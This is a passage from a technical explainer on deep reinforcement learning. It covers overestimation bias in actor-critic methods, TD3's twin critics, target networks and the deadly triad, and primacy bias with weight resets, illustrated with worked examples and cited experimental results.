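The first factor gives the direction in which a slightly different action would get a higher rating. The second gives the change in weights that would produce that action. The critic learns from a bootstrapped target that contains the actor's choice in the next state:

y = r + γQ(s′, π(s′))

Rewards affect the actor only through the critic's value estimates. If the critic overestimates the value of an action, the actor learns to take that action, and the inflated estimate then enters the critic's own training targets.

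### Why the highest estimate is usually too high

Suppose two actions both have a true value of 0, and each estimate is off by +1 or −1 with equal probability, independently of the other. Each estimate is right on average, but the higher of the two averages 0.5, because it is +1 three quarters of the time and −1 only when both errors are negative. With ten such actions, the highest estimate averages 0.998. This is maximisation bias, which *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* traces to a 1993 paper by Thrun and Schwartz.

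Bootstrapping lets small errors add up. Suppose each backup, meaning each calculation of a target from the next state's estimate, adds an upward error ε. The bias b then settles where

b = ε + γb, so b = ε/(1 − γ)

With ε = 0.1 and γ = 0.99, the bias settles at 10, a hundred times the error in a single backup. It reaches 5 after 69 backups.

Overestimation is usually uneven because the agent has much more data on some actions than on others. Unlike a uniform bias, uneven overestimation can change the ranking of actions.

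Fujimoto, van Hoof and Meger (2018) proved in *Addressing Function Approximation Error in Actor-Critic Methods* that overestimation occurs even when an actor only takes small steps toward actions the critic rates more highly and never computes an exact maximum. They compare a small step that follows the critic's ratings with a hypothetical one that follows the true values. The critic rates the policy resulting from the first step at least as highly as the policy resulting from the second, but the first policy's true value is no higher. So unless the critic undervalues the second policy on average, it must overvalue the first, which is the one the agent adopts.

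### How an overrated action spreads

Suppose the best action in state s′ is worth 50 and the critic's estimate is correct. A more violent movement is worth 40, but the critic's estimate for it is 60, so the actor shifts towards it. The replay buffer contains an earlier step that earned a reward of 1 and led to s′. The target for that step used to be 1 + 0.99 × 50 = 50.5. It is now 1 + 0.99 × 60 = 60.4, although the true expected return has fallen to 1 + 0.99 × 40 = 40.6. The critic's estimate for the earlier step rises, and the actor becomes more likely to select actions that lead to s′.

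The reward of 1 is real, but the robot earned it before reaching s′, so it provides no evidence about the violent movement. The robot has to try that movement to get corrective feedback. If it falls and the episode ends, the target is just the reward, which reveals the whole error. If it stumbles into other states whose values the critic overestimates, the bootstrapped target hides part of the error, as it can for Kaplowitz's households.

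A single trial also has little weight in training. Fujimoto and colleagues' agents draw 100 records per update from a buffer that grows to a million, so by the end of training each record is drawn about once in 10,000 updates. Meanwhile, the actor may switch to another overrated action before the critic has corrected its estimate of the first. If the agent keeps updating without collecting new data, there are no new trials to correct the critic's overestimates.

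Fujimoto and colleagues found good evidence that changes in the actor affect whether the critic's value estimates converge. On a task in which a simulated one-legged robot learns to hop, they trained a critic with a slowly updated target network, a faster one, and none. With a fixed policy, the estimates converged to similar values in all three cases, though they were more volatile without a target network. But fast-changing targets made the estimates diverge when the actor kept learning from the critic.

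They also measured the overestimation directly, on the hopping task and a task with a two-legged walker. The agent used deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG), which Lillicrap and colleagues introduced for simulated robots. They compared the critic's average estimate over 10,000 states with the discounted returns from 1,000 episodes, which started from states in the replay buffer and followed the current policy. The critic clearly overestimated the returns on both tasks.

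### Using two critics

One remedy is to choose the action with one set of estimates and take its value from another. If the errors in the two sets are independent, the second set does not systematically overestimate the value of the chosen action. In the example with two equally good actions, the expected error falls from 0.5 to 0. Van Hasselt proposed this double estimator for Q-learning in 2010. Double DQN, a 2016 version for deep networks, needs no additional network because it chooses the action with the online network and values it with the target network.

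Using the target network for the second value estimate hardly reduced overestimation in continuous control. The actor changes slowly, so the online and target networks are too similar to give independent estimates, and Fujimoto and colleagues measured about as much overestimation as with DDPG. Training two separate critics reduced the overestimation but did not eliminate it, because the critics shared a replay buffer and learned from each other's values.

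Fujimoto and colleagues therefore take the lower of the two critics' estimates, a method called clipped double Q-learning. An extension of the example with two actions shows how this compares. Suppose the second critic repeats the first critic's errors in some share of cases and makes independent errors in the rest. The expected error in the value of the chosen action is then:

| Share of repeated errors | One critic | Double estimator | Minimum of two |
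|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0 | −0.25 |
| 1/3 | 0.50 | 0.17 | 0 |
| 2/3 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The minimum of the critics' estimates is unbiased only at one degree of overlap between the critics. It is too low when they are more independent than that and too high when they are more alike, and the method does not measure which case applies.

### What TD3 changed and how much it helped

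Fujimoto and colleagues combined the minimum with two other changes and called the result twin delayed deep deterministic policy gradient, or TD3. Its target is

y = r + γ min[Q₁(s′, ã), Q₂(s′, ã)], with ã = π(s′) + noise

where delayed copies supply both critics and the actor. Each change interrupts the loop at a different point:

- The minimum keeps an overrated value out of the target unless both critics overrate the action.
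- The actor updates only once for every two critic updates, which gives the critic time to reduce an error before the actor follows it.
- The noise smooths the target. If the critic has a narrow peak at one action, the target reflects the values of nearby actions too, so the peak contributes less.

The main experiments cover seven simulated control tasks, with ten training runs of a million steps on each. TD3 matched or beat the five other methods in the comparison. The researchers also tested its parts separately on four of the tasks, with these average returns at the end of training:

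| Method | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Walker2d | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retuned DDPG | 8,401 | 1,062 | 2,362 | 564 |
| Retuned DDPG with the minimum | 6,470 | 1,134 | 3,979 | 3,819 |
| Full TD3 | 9,533 | 3,305 | 4,565 | 4,185 |
| TD3 without the minimum | 9,793 | 1,837 | 2,579 | 850 |
| TD3 without delayed actor updates | 9,591 | 2,407 | 4,696 | 3,754 |
| TD3 without smoothing | 8,988 | 2,393 | 4,034 | 4,155 |
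| TD3 with a double estimator instead | 9,434 | 1,774 | 3,100 | 2,446 |

On Ant, a four-legged robot, the minimum accounts for nearly all of the improvement. On Hopper no single change has much effect, but the three together triple the return. On HalfCheetah the minimum lowers the return when it is the only change, and TD3 does slightly better without it. Ordinary tuning also raised DDPG's return on HalfCheetah from 3,163 to 8,401 before any of the three changes were made.

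The order of the methods' returns on Hopper, Walker2d and Ant fits Fujimoto and colleagues' explanation that TD3 works by reducing overestimation. The double estimator removes some of the overestimation and does worse than the minimum, which removes more. But these returns do not prove the explanation, because, as Fujimoto and colleagues point out, the minimum also favours states where the critics' errors vary little, which could itself make learning steadier.

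Later work supports using separate critics and, for robots, clipping in particular. In Atari games, the method in *Deep Double Q-learning* (2025) overestimates less than Double DQN, even when it makes twice its usual number of updates. In continuous control, *ADDQ* (2025) reports that a plain double estimator performs much worse than the clipped one.

### When pessimism hides the better action

Fujimoto and colleagues preferred underestimation to overestimation because the actor avoids underrated actions, so the values of those actions seldom enter later targets. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also considers underestimation usually less dangerous, since it may only slow improvement. But a low estimate can cause the hot stove effect, and taking the minimum of the two critics' estimates can make this worse, because the critics tend to disagree most about actions the agent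 has rarely tried.

Gao, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Weighting with Pessimistic Critic for Mitigating Overestimation in Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning*, illustrate how a penalty for uncertainty can make a better action look worse. In their example, a familiar action is worth 1 and an untried one is worth 2. The critic overrates the untried action by 0.1, and the method subtracts 0.5 because the estimate is uncertain. For the familiar action, the error and the penalty are both 0.01. They conclude that the ranking reverses, but with these numbers the untried action still scores higher, at 1.6 against 1.0. The penalty on the untried action would have to exceed 1.1 to reverse the ranking. At 1.2, the untried action would score 0.9, and the actor would stay with the familiar one. The agent would then never collect the data that could reduce the uncertainty, so the penalty would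 remain.

How much pessimism is too much depends on the task. For two critics, the minimum equals their average minus one standard deviation, and many newer methods make the size of this deduction adjustable. Özalp (2026), in *Stochastic Actor-Critic*, uses a single critic that outputs both a mean and a standard deviation, and subtracts β standard deviations from the mean. Here the standard deviation measures how much the one-step target varies, not how much several critics disagree. The final scores for three of the nine tasks show how much the best β can differ:

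| Task | β = 0 | β = 0.125 | β = 0.25 | β = 0.375 | β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 1,132 | 1,309 | 2,643 | 3,318 | 3,364 |
| Ant | 5,264 | 7,083 | 6,907 | 6,246 | 4,834 |
| LunarLander | 266 | 264 | 157 | 14 | −78 |

As β increased, the critic went from overestimating values to underestimating them, and the underestimation caused the agent to get stuck on some tasks. A setting of β that tripled the score on Hopper led to very poor performance on the landing task.

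Özalp argues that methods should penalise randomness in the outcomes rather than the critic's lack of data, because a lack of data is a reason to explore. In the experiments, penalising randomness did better than taking the minimum of two similar critics on eight of the nine tasks. However, the comparison favours the penalty, because Özalp picked the best β and dropout setting for each task. The penalty also changes the agent's objective. In a small navigation problem, agents with a high β took a detour around a danger zone that an agent maximising its average return would have crossed.

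Taking the minimum over more critics makes value estimates more pessimistic. *Controlling Overestimation Bias with Truncated Mixture of Continuous Distributional Quantile Critics* (2020) varied the number of critics in soft actor-critic, the method to which Kumar and colleagues added DisCor, and found no improvement on soft actor-critic's published results. In *Adaptive Ensemble Aggregation for Actor-Critics*, Werge, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained agents with ten critics and 20 updates per step. An agent that used the minimum of all ten critics scored 1 on Ant. REDQ, an earlier method that takes the minimum of two critics drawn at random from the ten and trains the actor on the average of all ten, scored 4,828.

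Their own method learns how much pessimism to use. It adds κ times the critics' average disagreement to their average estimate, using separate values of κ for the critic's target and the actor, and adjusts both during training. It beat REDQ on 10 of 14 tasks. The largest gap was on a task in which a hopping robot must stand upright, where it scored 935 and REDQ scored 109. The κ for the target usually became negative, while the one for the actor stayed near zero or became positive. This suggests that pessimism is more useful in the targets than in the choice of actions, although the best amounts varied between tasks.

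### Many updates on little data

Real robots collect data slowly, so researchers often make many updates for each new step. The extra updates also give the critic more chances to learn from its own inflated values before another trial can correct them.

Hussing, Voelcker and colleagues (2024), in *Dissecting Deep RL with High Update Ratios*, tested an extreme case. A soft actor-critic agent collected 1,000 random samples on a task in which a simulated finger spins an object. It then made 25,000, 50,000 or 100,000 updates on those samples alone before training continued as usual. Rewards on this task lie between 0 and 1 and γ is 0.99, so no true value can exceed 100. The critic's value estimates started at a reasonable level and then diverged. New data could correct them, but agents that had made more updates took longer to start learning again.

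These critics gave huge values even on their own training data, where an overfitted critic should be accurate. Hussing and colleagues suspected that the critics first overestimated actions missing from the data, and that these inflated values then entered the targets. When they added a term that kept the actor close to recorded actions, the values diverged much less, but still somewhat. They also suspected the optimiser, Adam, because its running averages of past gradients may keep pushing the values upwards.

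Taking the minimum of two critics did not prevent any of this. The minimum corrects an inflated estimate only if the other critic is closer to the truth, but here both critics learned from the same few samples and the same targets.

A change to the critic's architecture worked better. Before the last layer, Hussing and colleagues divide the vector of features x by its length:

f(x) = x/‖x‖

Normalising the features stops them from growing without limit, so only the last layer sets the scale of the values. With this one-line change, the values did not diverge even after 100,000 updates, and the agent started learning at once. The change also helped in ordinary training. On tasks with a simulated dog, which are very hard for this kind of agent, soft actor-critic did no better than random behaviour, even when the researchers periodically reset its weights. With normalised features, it did very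 well with a single update per step.

The two problems need separate treatment, because some agents with normalised features but only one critic still learned unstably. On one hopping task, though, a single critic did better than two, probably because using two made the value estimates too pessimistic.

In *Overestimation, Overfitting, and Plasticity in Actor-Critic*, Nauman, Bortkiewicz and colleagues (2024) compared more than 60 variants of soft actor-critic on 14 tasks, with ten runs each. General techniques for stabilising neural networks reduced overestimation more than pessimistic critics did. One of the best was layer normalisation, which rescales the signals inside each layer to a standard range. Using the minimum of two critics' estimates improved performance on walking and running tasks but considerably reduced it on robot arm tasks. Layer normalisation also did poorly on the arm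 tasks, where limiting the network's weights worked better.

More recent methods restrict the network in several places. *Scaling CrossQ with Weight Normalization* (Palenicek, Vogt and Peters, 2025) started from an algorithm whose value errors could explode when it made more updates per step. With the size of the critic's weights held constant, average performance over 15 tasks improved steadily as updates increased from one per step to ten. *FlashSAC* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) limits weights, features and gradients, but also makes far fewer updates. Its agent collects data from 1,024 simulations at once and makes only two updates for every 1,024 new records, using a larger network and larger batches to learn more from each update. It outperformed strong baselines across more than 60 tasks. Updating less often suits fast simulators, where new data are quick to collect, while limits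 on the network matter more when every trial takes place on a real robot.

### Standard practice in 2026

Continuous-control methods still usually start with two critics, the minimum of their estimates, and slowly updated target networks. *FastTD3* (2025) adapted TD3 to large parallel simulations of humanoid robots, and *QF3* (2026), which builds on it, keeps all three. Larger ensembles of critics are also common. *VaDar* (2026) calls them the standard remedy for overestimation and uses ten critics by default. According to *Functional Critics for Off-Policy Actor-Critic* (2025), many modern systems owe a substantial part of their performance to combining ensembles with normalisation and frequent updates.

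Actor-critic methods no longer always need to use the lower of two critics' estimates. In *Learning Sim-to-Real Humanoid Locomotion in 15 Minutes*, Seo, Sferrazza and colleagues (2025) used layer normalisation and two critics to train a humanoid robot to walk over rough terrain. The robot learned better when the target used the average of the two estimates instead of the lower one.

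## What target networks change and what they leave alone

Kuriksha's households and most actor-critic agents compute their learning targets with a delayed copy of the network. The delay clearly changes when an error reaches the next target. Whether it also changes the final result of learning is harder to tell from a large experiment, but a two-state problem is small enough to work out completely.

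### Two states and one weight

John Tsitsiklis and Benjamin Van Roy devised the problem in the 1990s. State A always leads to state B, and B always leads back to itself. Every reward is 0, so both states are worth 0. The agent has a single weight, w, and estimates A's value as w and B's as 2w. It can represent the correct values exactly, with w = 0.

Suppose a share p of the training records comes from B and the rest from A. The target network holds an older weight w̄, so the target for both states is 2γw̄. If the online network trains until it fits these targets as closely as it can, it minimises

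(1 − p)(w − 2γw̄)² + p(2w − 2γw̄)²

The minimum is at

w = Fw̄, with F = 2γ(1 + p)/(1 + 3p)

The agent then copies the new weight into the target network and starts the next round. Each round multiplies the weight by F, so the estimates shrink to 0 if F is below 1 and grow without limit if F is above 1. At γ = 0.99, F is 1.98 when all the records come from A, 1.19 when half of them do, and 0.99 when none do. F falls below 1 only when p exceeds about 0.96.

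The threshold is high because the two states share the weight w, but a record from A changes it much more than a record from B does. The target for A is nearly twice A's estimate, so a record from A raises w, and B's estimate rises with it. The target for B is only 1% below B's estimate, so it takes more than 24 records from B to offset one from A.

An agent that gathers its own data in this example soon reaches B and stays there, so nearly all its records come from B and it learns the right values. This can change if someone returns the agent to A at fixed intervals. When the interval is 26 steps, 25 of every 26 records come from B and the estimates shrink, but when it is 25 steps, the estimates grow.

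Ordinary updates without a target network have the same threshold. On average, each one changes the weight by

ηw[2γ(1 + p) − (1 + 3p)]

where η is the learning rate. The bracket is positive exactly when F is above 1. If the agent copies its weight every m updates, each round multiplies the weight by

F + (1 − F)[1 − η(1 + 3p)]ᵐ

As long as η(1 + 3p) is less than 1, this factor is on the same side of 1 as F for every m. A copy updated as a slow average has the same threshold. The data mix therefore determines whether the agent learns the right values, and the delay affects only the speed. The table shows w after 1,000 updates, starting at 1, with η = 0.01.

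| Target | Half the records from B | 99% of the records from B |
|---|---|---|
| No delay | 109 | 0.74 |
| Copy every 100 updates | 4.9 | 0.93 |
| Copy every 1,000 updates | 1.19 | 0.99 |

A slower copy holds back the divergence in the middle column, but it also holds back the correct learning in the last one.

Van Hasselt, Doron and colleagues also note in *Deep Reinforcement Learning and the Deadly Triad* (2018) that a target network only slows the divergence here. They found that learning one extra number can prevent it. If the estimates are w(1 + u) and w(2 + u), and the agent learns both u and w, the values grow at first but then settle at 0.

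### The deadly triad in 57 Atari games

Three conditions together cause the problem. One weight serves two states, which is a simple case of function approximation. The target includes the agent's own estimate, which is bootstrapping. The data are off-policy, because A and B do not appear in them as often as the agent would visit those states under its own policy. Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto call this combination the deadly triad in their reinforcement learning textbook, because it can make value estimates diverge.

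Removing any one ingredient solves the two-state problem. If each state has its own weight, B's estimate shrinks by 1% a round and A's follows it. If the agent uses observed returns as targets, every target is 0. If the data is on-policy, p is close to 1.

Deep Q-learning has all three ingredients and often works anyway. Van Hasselt and colleagues studied when it fails by training 336 variants of a deep Q-network on 57 Atari games, three times each, for about 20 million frames per run. The variants differed in how they computed the target, how many observed rewards the target included, how large the network was, and how strongly replay favoured records with large errors. Rewards lay between −1 and 1 and γ was 0.99, so no true value could exceed 100 in absolute value. The researchers used the term "soft divergence" for cases where an estimate passed that limit.

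No run's estimates grew without bound, but soft divergence was common. It occurred in 61% of runs with plain Q-learning, which uses the online network both to choose the next action and to estimate its value. The rate fell to 33% with a double estimator that chose the action with the delayed copy and took the value from the online network. It was about 10% with the usual double estimator, Double DQN, which chooses the action with the online network and takes the value from the delayed copy. Both double estimators separate the choice from the value, so the drop from 33% to 10% is good evidence that taking the value from the delayed copy helps beyond any reduction in overestimation.

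Plain Q-learning also diverged softly less often when its targets contained more observed rewards, in 94% of runs with one reward and 21% with ten. The two-state problem suggests why. With n observed rewards, the agent discounts its own estimate by γⁿ, so F becomes 2γⁿ(1 + p)/(1 + 3p). Raising n from 1 to 10 lowers the threshold for p from 0.96 to 0.68. Longer returns therefore lower F, which a target network cannot do.

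The data mix still affected divergence when the agent had a target network. As replay favoured large errors more strongly, the rate of soft divergence rose from 52% to 77% for plain Q-learning and from 2% to 23% for the usual double estimator. With plain Q-learning, larger networks played better than small ones but diverged more often (67% against 53%). The higher divergence rate surprised the researchers, who had expected larger networks to behave more like a table of separate values.

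Soft divergence was often temporary, and many estimates rose above a million but later fell back below 100. Agents with impossible values usually scored worse, but some played reasonably well with values around 1,000, probably because the inflated estimates still ranked the actions in roughly the right order.

The best-scoring variant had no target network. It used plain Q-learning with ten observed rewards per target, a large network and uniform replay. The runs were too short to reach top scores, so a target network might still have helped later in training.

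### When a delayed copy decides the outcome

In some problems, the delay determines whether learning converges. *Target-Based Temporal Difference Learning* (2019) gave an early convergence analysis for agents that estimate values as a linear function of features, as in the two-state problem, and that evaluate a policy without trying to improve it.

Fellows, Smith and Whiteson (2023), in *Why Target Networks Stabilise Temporal Difference Methods*, extended the analysis to neural networks and off-policy data. They treat all the updates between two copies as one large step. With a single update per copy, this step is an ordinary update, and with more updates it gets closer to a full fit. They prove that a long enough copying period makes learning stable. The main conditions are that repeated full fits converge and that the learning rate is small but fixed. If the learning rate shrinks to zero,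 a target network does not change whether learning converges.

One test of target networks used a well-known problem by Leemon Baird in which every reward is 0 and ordinary updates diverge. With γ = 0.99 and η = 0.01, the weights diverged when the agent copied them to the target network every 1, 5 or 10 updates, and converged when it copied them every 500 or more.

The two problems differ in how well the agent can fit its targets. The standard version of Baird's problem has eight weights for seven states, so a full fit matches every target exactly. Each round then shrinks the largest error by at least 1%, whatever the data mix. The other problem has a single weight, which cannot match the targets for both A and B, so the fit is a compromise that depends on p.

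In the two-state problem with half the data from each state, no regulariser of the kind Fellows and colleagues propose can make full fits converge without moving the solution, although they state that a suitable one always can. The regulariser vanishes when the online and delayed weights agree, so ordinary updates still push w away from 0. Because there is only one weight, any regularised fit that settles must then settle further from 0 than it started.

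*Target Updates May Stabilize Linear Q-Learning* (Lee, 2026) analyses agents that also choose the highest-rated action. Each round multiplies the agent's error by a matrix that depends on which actions currently have the highest ratings. Lee therefore uses the joint spectral radius, the fastest long-run growth rate that any sequence of these matrices could produce. A radius below 1 guarantees convergence, but a radius above 1 does not imply divergence. Lee finds that this guarantee can hold for ordinary updates and fail for full fits, or the reverse.

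- If the guarantee holds for full fits, it also holds for every sufficiently long copying period and every sufficiently slow average, even when ordinary updates fail.
- If it holds for ordinary updates but full fits have a radius above 1, it fails for long copying periods.
- If it holds for both, it can still fail for some period in between. If it fails for both, some period in between may work.

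A target network can cause divergence in a modified version of the two-state problem. If B's estimate is −2w instead of 2w and all the records come from A, a full fit gives w = −1.98w̄, so the weight changes sign and nearly doubles in size every round. Ordinary updates with η = 0.1 multiply the weight by about 0.70 each time and converge. The agent still converges if it copies the weight to the target network every 10 updates, but diverges if it copies every 11.

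### Guarantees that need more than a delay

Some proofs cover more problems by combining the target network with a second technique. In *Target Network and Truncation Overcome The Deadly Triad in Q-Learning*, Chen, Clarke and Maguluri (2022) cap every estimate in a target at the largest possible return, which is 1/(1 − γ) when rewards lie between 0 and 1. They prove that this truncation and a target network together keep linear Q-learning stable if the agent explores enough, and point out that a target network alone would not.

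A stable estimate can still be badly wrong. In the original two-state problem with half the records from B, truncation stops w from growing past 59.4, although the right value is 0. The theorem allows for such errors because its bound includes a term for how poorly the features can fit the targets. This term is divided by 1 − γ, which multiplies it by 100 when γ = 0.99.

In *Breaking the Deadly Triad with a Target Network*, Zhang, Yao and Whiteson (2021) prove convergence for several algorithms that combine a target network with a penalty on large weights. Adding a penalty κw² to the two-state problem changes F to 2γ(1 + p)/(1 + 3p + κ). With half the records from B, any κ above 0.47 is enough for convergence. Ordinary updates with the same penalty have the same threshold, so in this case the target network adds nothing to the penalty's effect.

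The penalty happens to be harmless here because the right weight is 0. In other problems, it changes the values the agent finally learns. Chen, Clarke and Maguluri object that such methods in effect solve a different problem with a much smaller discount factor.

### Does the path change the destination?

In *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, Kang (2026) argues that target networks "stabilize the trajectory" of learning without changing where it ends up. The note is about inferring what experts want from a fixed log of their decisions. Kang shows that if every fit runs to completion, learning with a target network is the same as a series of regressions. If the series converges, it ends at a projected fixed point, a set of values that stays the same when the agent computes new targets from it and fits them as closely as it can.

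Lee proves that ordinary updates and full fits have exactly the same fixed points. The convergence results concern whether the agent reaches one. In Baird's problem, it does so only if the delay is long enough. In the two-state problem with half the records from B, 0 is a fixed point, but the agent moves away from it with or without a target network.

Reaching a fixed point does not guarantee correct values. If the network can represent the true values and there is only one fixed point, the agent learns those values. Otherwise it may settle on a compromise that depends on the mix of training data, and updating the target network more slowly cannot improve that compromise.

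Kang's distinction between path and destination is clearest when there is only one fixed point, as in Lee's convergence guarantees. With a neural network there may be several, and the target network can then affect where the agent ends up, as it could for the over-saving household.

The distinction also depends on a fixed sampling distribution. Kang works with a fixed log, and Lee's proofs hold the sampling distribution p constant. An agent that gathers its own data visits different states as its estimates change, so a more stable path can also change p. None of these convergence results shows that the new distribution would be better.

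### The cost of an old target

Delay has a cost even when learning would converge anyway. Suppose the agent keeps a separate value for every state and action and updates all of them together, without noise. According to Lee, m updates followed by one copy then multiply the largest error by at most

γ + (1 − γ)(1 − η)ᵐ

With γ = 0.99 and η = 0.1, halving the error takes about 690 updates with no delay. It takes about 1,060 if the agent copies every 10 updates, 6,900 if it copies every 100, and 69,000 if it copies every 1,000. When the period between copies is long, most updates fit the estimate more closely to targets that are already outdated.

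When rewards and transitions are random, waiting longer between target updates can help, because a longer fit averages out more noise. *The Role of Target Update Frequencies in Q-Learning* (Weissmann, Aach and colleagues, 2026) shows that the expected error after each copy is at most γ times the previous error plus the error of the fit. Early in training, the agent's values are so far off that even a rough fit improves them. Later, the error of the fit dominates, and the agent needs longer fits to improve further.

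They prove that the copying period should therefore grow during training, by a factor of γ^(−2/3) per copy. At γ = 0.99 this is an increase of about 0.7%, so the period doubles about every 103 copies. In theory, this saves only a logarithmic factor over the best fixed period.

The practical benefit looked larger in experiments on a small grid world and a lunar-landing task. Agents with short fixed periods between target-network updates sometimes failed completely, those with medium periods learned quickly and then stalled, and those with long periods learned slowly but succeeded. Lengthening the period during training made learning much steadier, and it did no harm when the starting period was already long.

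### Checking the delayed target against the online network

Pleiss, Harrison and Schiffer (2026), in *Target-Aligned Reinforcement Learning*, keep the copying period unchanged and select which records the agent learns from. The agent draws twice as many records as it needs and computes each record's target with both networks. It then trains on the half where the two targets agree most closely, still using the delayed target.

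To score the agreement, let δ̄ be the delayed target minus the current estimate, and δ the online target minus the current estimate. The score is 1 if the two have the same sign and δ is at least as large as δ̄. Otherwise it is

|δ| / (|δ| + |δ − δ̄|)

Suppose the current estimate is 10 and the delayed target is 12. An online target of 15 gives a score of 1, because the delayed target moves the estimate in the same direction but less far. An online target of 11 gives 0.5, and one of 9 gives 0.25. In the last two cases, the agent would probably have to undo an update towards 12 after the next copy.

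In four simplified Atari games, the online network was closer to the next target network than the current target network was in 98% of snapshots. This is expected, because the next target network is a later copy of the online network, but it supports using the online network as a preview of the next target.

The method achieved a higher peak score than a standard double deep Q-network in eight of ten Atari games. The median gain was 38%, with a wide 95% confidence interval of 4% to 99%, and training took only 3% longer. A network that simply trained on twice as many records per update did no better than the standard one. With the method added, soft actor-critic, which uses a slow average, learned faster on five of six control tasks, and its average score over training rose from 0.640 to 0.705 on a scale from 0 to 1.

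The most direct evidence about old targets comes from making the copying period ten times longer in the simplified games. The score of an ordinary deep Q-network fell from 0.292 to 0.226, while the score with target alignment fell only from 0.420 to 0.411. When the agent kept the records with the largest errors instead of the best-aligned ones, it scored 74% below the ordinary network.

But agreement between the networks indicates only that the target is recent. The two networks are identical immediately after each copy, so every record then scores 1, even if its target is badly biased. Pleiss and colleagues acknowledge that both networks can be wrong in the same direction.

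*Faster Deep Reinforcement Learning with Slower Online Network* (Asadi, Fakoor and colleagues, 2021) also brings the two networks closer together, but by giving the online network an incentive to stay near the delayed copy. This makes the online network less sensitive to noisy updates. The change significantly improved the Atari scores of both a standard deep Q-network and Rainbow, a stronger agent that combines several refinements.

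### Learning without a target network

Target networks remain the standard choice in value-based methods, according to Pleiss and colleagues, but some agents do without one. *Simplifying Deep Temporal Difference Learning* (2024) introduced PQN, a form of deep Q-learning with neither a target network nor a large replay buffer. PQN runs many copies of the environment in parallel and relies on layer normalisation to keep learning stable. The paper also analyses theoretically why layer normalisation and a penalty on large weights stabilise learning.

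PQN trained 50 times faster on Atari than the traditional deep Q-network setup, used 26 GB less memory, and needed no more experience. Most of the speedup comes from hardware, because the traditional setup runs a single game on a CPU while PQN runs everything on a GPU.

According to *Hadamax Encoding* (2025), PQN also replaces the one-step target with a λ-return, a weighted mix of targets that contain different numbers of observed rewards. The λ-return ranges from the one-step target of ordinary Q-learning at λ = 0 to the full observed return at λ = 1.

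These changes weaken all three parts of the deadly triad. Training on fresh records keeps the data close to what the current policy produces. A λ-return gives less weight to the agent's own estimates. Normalisation restricts the function approximation.

The two-state problem roughly illustrates how normalisation can help. If the agent divides each state's feature, 1 or 2, by its own length, as Hussing and colleagues did in their critics, both features become 1 and both states have the estimate w. F is then γ, or 0.99, for every data mix. But the agent can no longer give A and B different values. A real network loses much less, because it has many features per state and the proportions between them can still distinguish states.

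### Which errors a delayed copy can stop

A target network can stop an error that would disappear if the target stayed fixed for a while, such as one caused by a few unlucky updates. It can also make learning converge when ordinary updates would diverge but fitting the value function fully to each fixed target would not, as in Baird's counterexample.

A target network cannot stop an error that each new fit reproduces. *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes one in Atari games. The Q-network has a separate output for each action, but all the outputs share the same processing of the screen. If moving left earns a reward, the estimate for moving left rises in that frame and also in the next one, which looks almost the same. Moving left may then seem best in the next frame too, so the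 target for the first frame becomes the reward plus the discounted value of moving left again.

The agent thus learns as if it would earn the reward at every step. In the worst case, the estimate for a reward of 1 climbs towards 1/(1 − γ), which is 100 at γ = 0.99, even if the agent can earn it only once. This can happen even though the targets come from a delayed copy of the network. If the estimates for the two frames moved exactly together, they would cover half the distance to 100 in 69 copies. At the copying interval in the study by van Hasselt and colleagues, that is about 690,000 frames, a small part of a 20-million-frame run.

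Evidence that this happens in practice is limited. In the game Alien, the best-rated next action matched the previous action more often than expected by chance. But Alien takes place in a maze, where continuing in the same direction is often the right move.

If the target network already contains the error, as when both networks share an over-saving rule, updating it more slowly only makes the error last longer. A target network also cannot help when the error does not pass through a bootstrapped target, as with the learner that gave up on a good but risky option. It cannot help when the gradient is zero either, as with the household stuck without savings.

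## Early experience and another agent's experience

When an agent keeps performing badly, either its training data is poor or its network cannot learn from that data. Ordinary training rarely shows which, because the same network generates the data and learns from it. Two sets of experiments separated these roles by training one network on data that another had generated.

### Training too hard on early records

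Nikishin, Schwarzer and colleagues (2022), in *The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, studied agents that overfit their first experiences and then learn poorly from later ones. They named this problem "primacy bias" after a human tendency to give more weight to the first facts in a series.

If a replay buffer never discards anything, the agent trains more often on early records, because they are available for longer. Suppose an agent makes one update per step for a million steps, and each update draws 100 records at random. By the end, it will have drawn the record from step 1,000 about 690 times and the record from step 500,000 about 70 times. Doubling the number of updates per step would double both numbers.

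Nikishin and colleagues tested an extreme case they call heavy priming. A soft actor-critic agent, learning to make a simulated four-legged robot run, collected 100 records and made 100,000 updates on them. Training then continued as usual, with one update per step. After almost a million new records, the agent still had not recovered. A penalty on large weights, which often reduces overfitting, made almost no difference at any of the 11 strengths they tried.

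### A new agent with the failed agent's records

The next experiment used a more realistic setting of nine updates per step, and the agent again did poorly on the running task. The researchers then gave its replay buffer to a new agent with random weights and the same settings. The new agent improved rapidly and came close to the best possible performance.

The failed agent had therefore collected useful records that it could not itself learn from. However, the new agent also added its own records to the buffer, so the experiment does not show that the old records alone would have been enough.

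A failed run on another task supports the same conclusion. DrQ, an agent that learns control from images, had to swing up a pole and balance it, and earned a reward only when it succeeded. About 2% of the attempts in its buffer had reached the goal, but it did not learn from them and made no progress.

### Resets that keep the replay buffer

Nikishin and colleagues propose periodically replacing some or all of the network's weights with random ones while keeping the replay buffer. They reset the whole soft actor-critic agent every 200,000 steps. For SPR, an agent that learns Atari games from little play, they reset only the last of five layers, because resetting the whole network noticeably hurt performance. The earlier layers probably hold much of what the agent has learned about processing the screen images.

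With the best settings for each version, resets raised soft actor-critic's average score from 501 to 656 out of 1,000, and DrQ's from 569 to 762. SPR rose from 0.38 to 0.48 on a scale where 0 is random play and 1 is human performance. These averages leave out the highest and lowest quarters of the results. SPR's plain average rose much more, from 0.58 to 0.91, but more than half of that gain came from one game, Up N Down.

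The benefit depends heavily on how many updates the agent makes per step, as these scores for soft actor-critic show:

| Updates per step | Without resets | With resets |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 401 |
| 9 | 459 | 628 |
| 32 | 301 | 651 |
| 128 | 149 | 584 |
| 256 | 39 | 520 |

With one update per step, resets seem to hurt performance, although the confidence intervals overlap. They help mainly by letting the agent learn more from each record without the damage that frequent updates otherwise cause.

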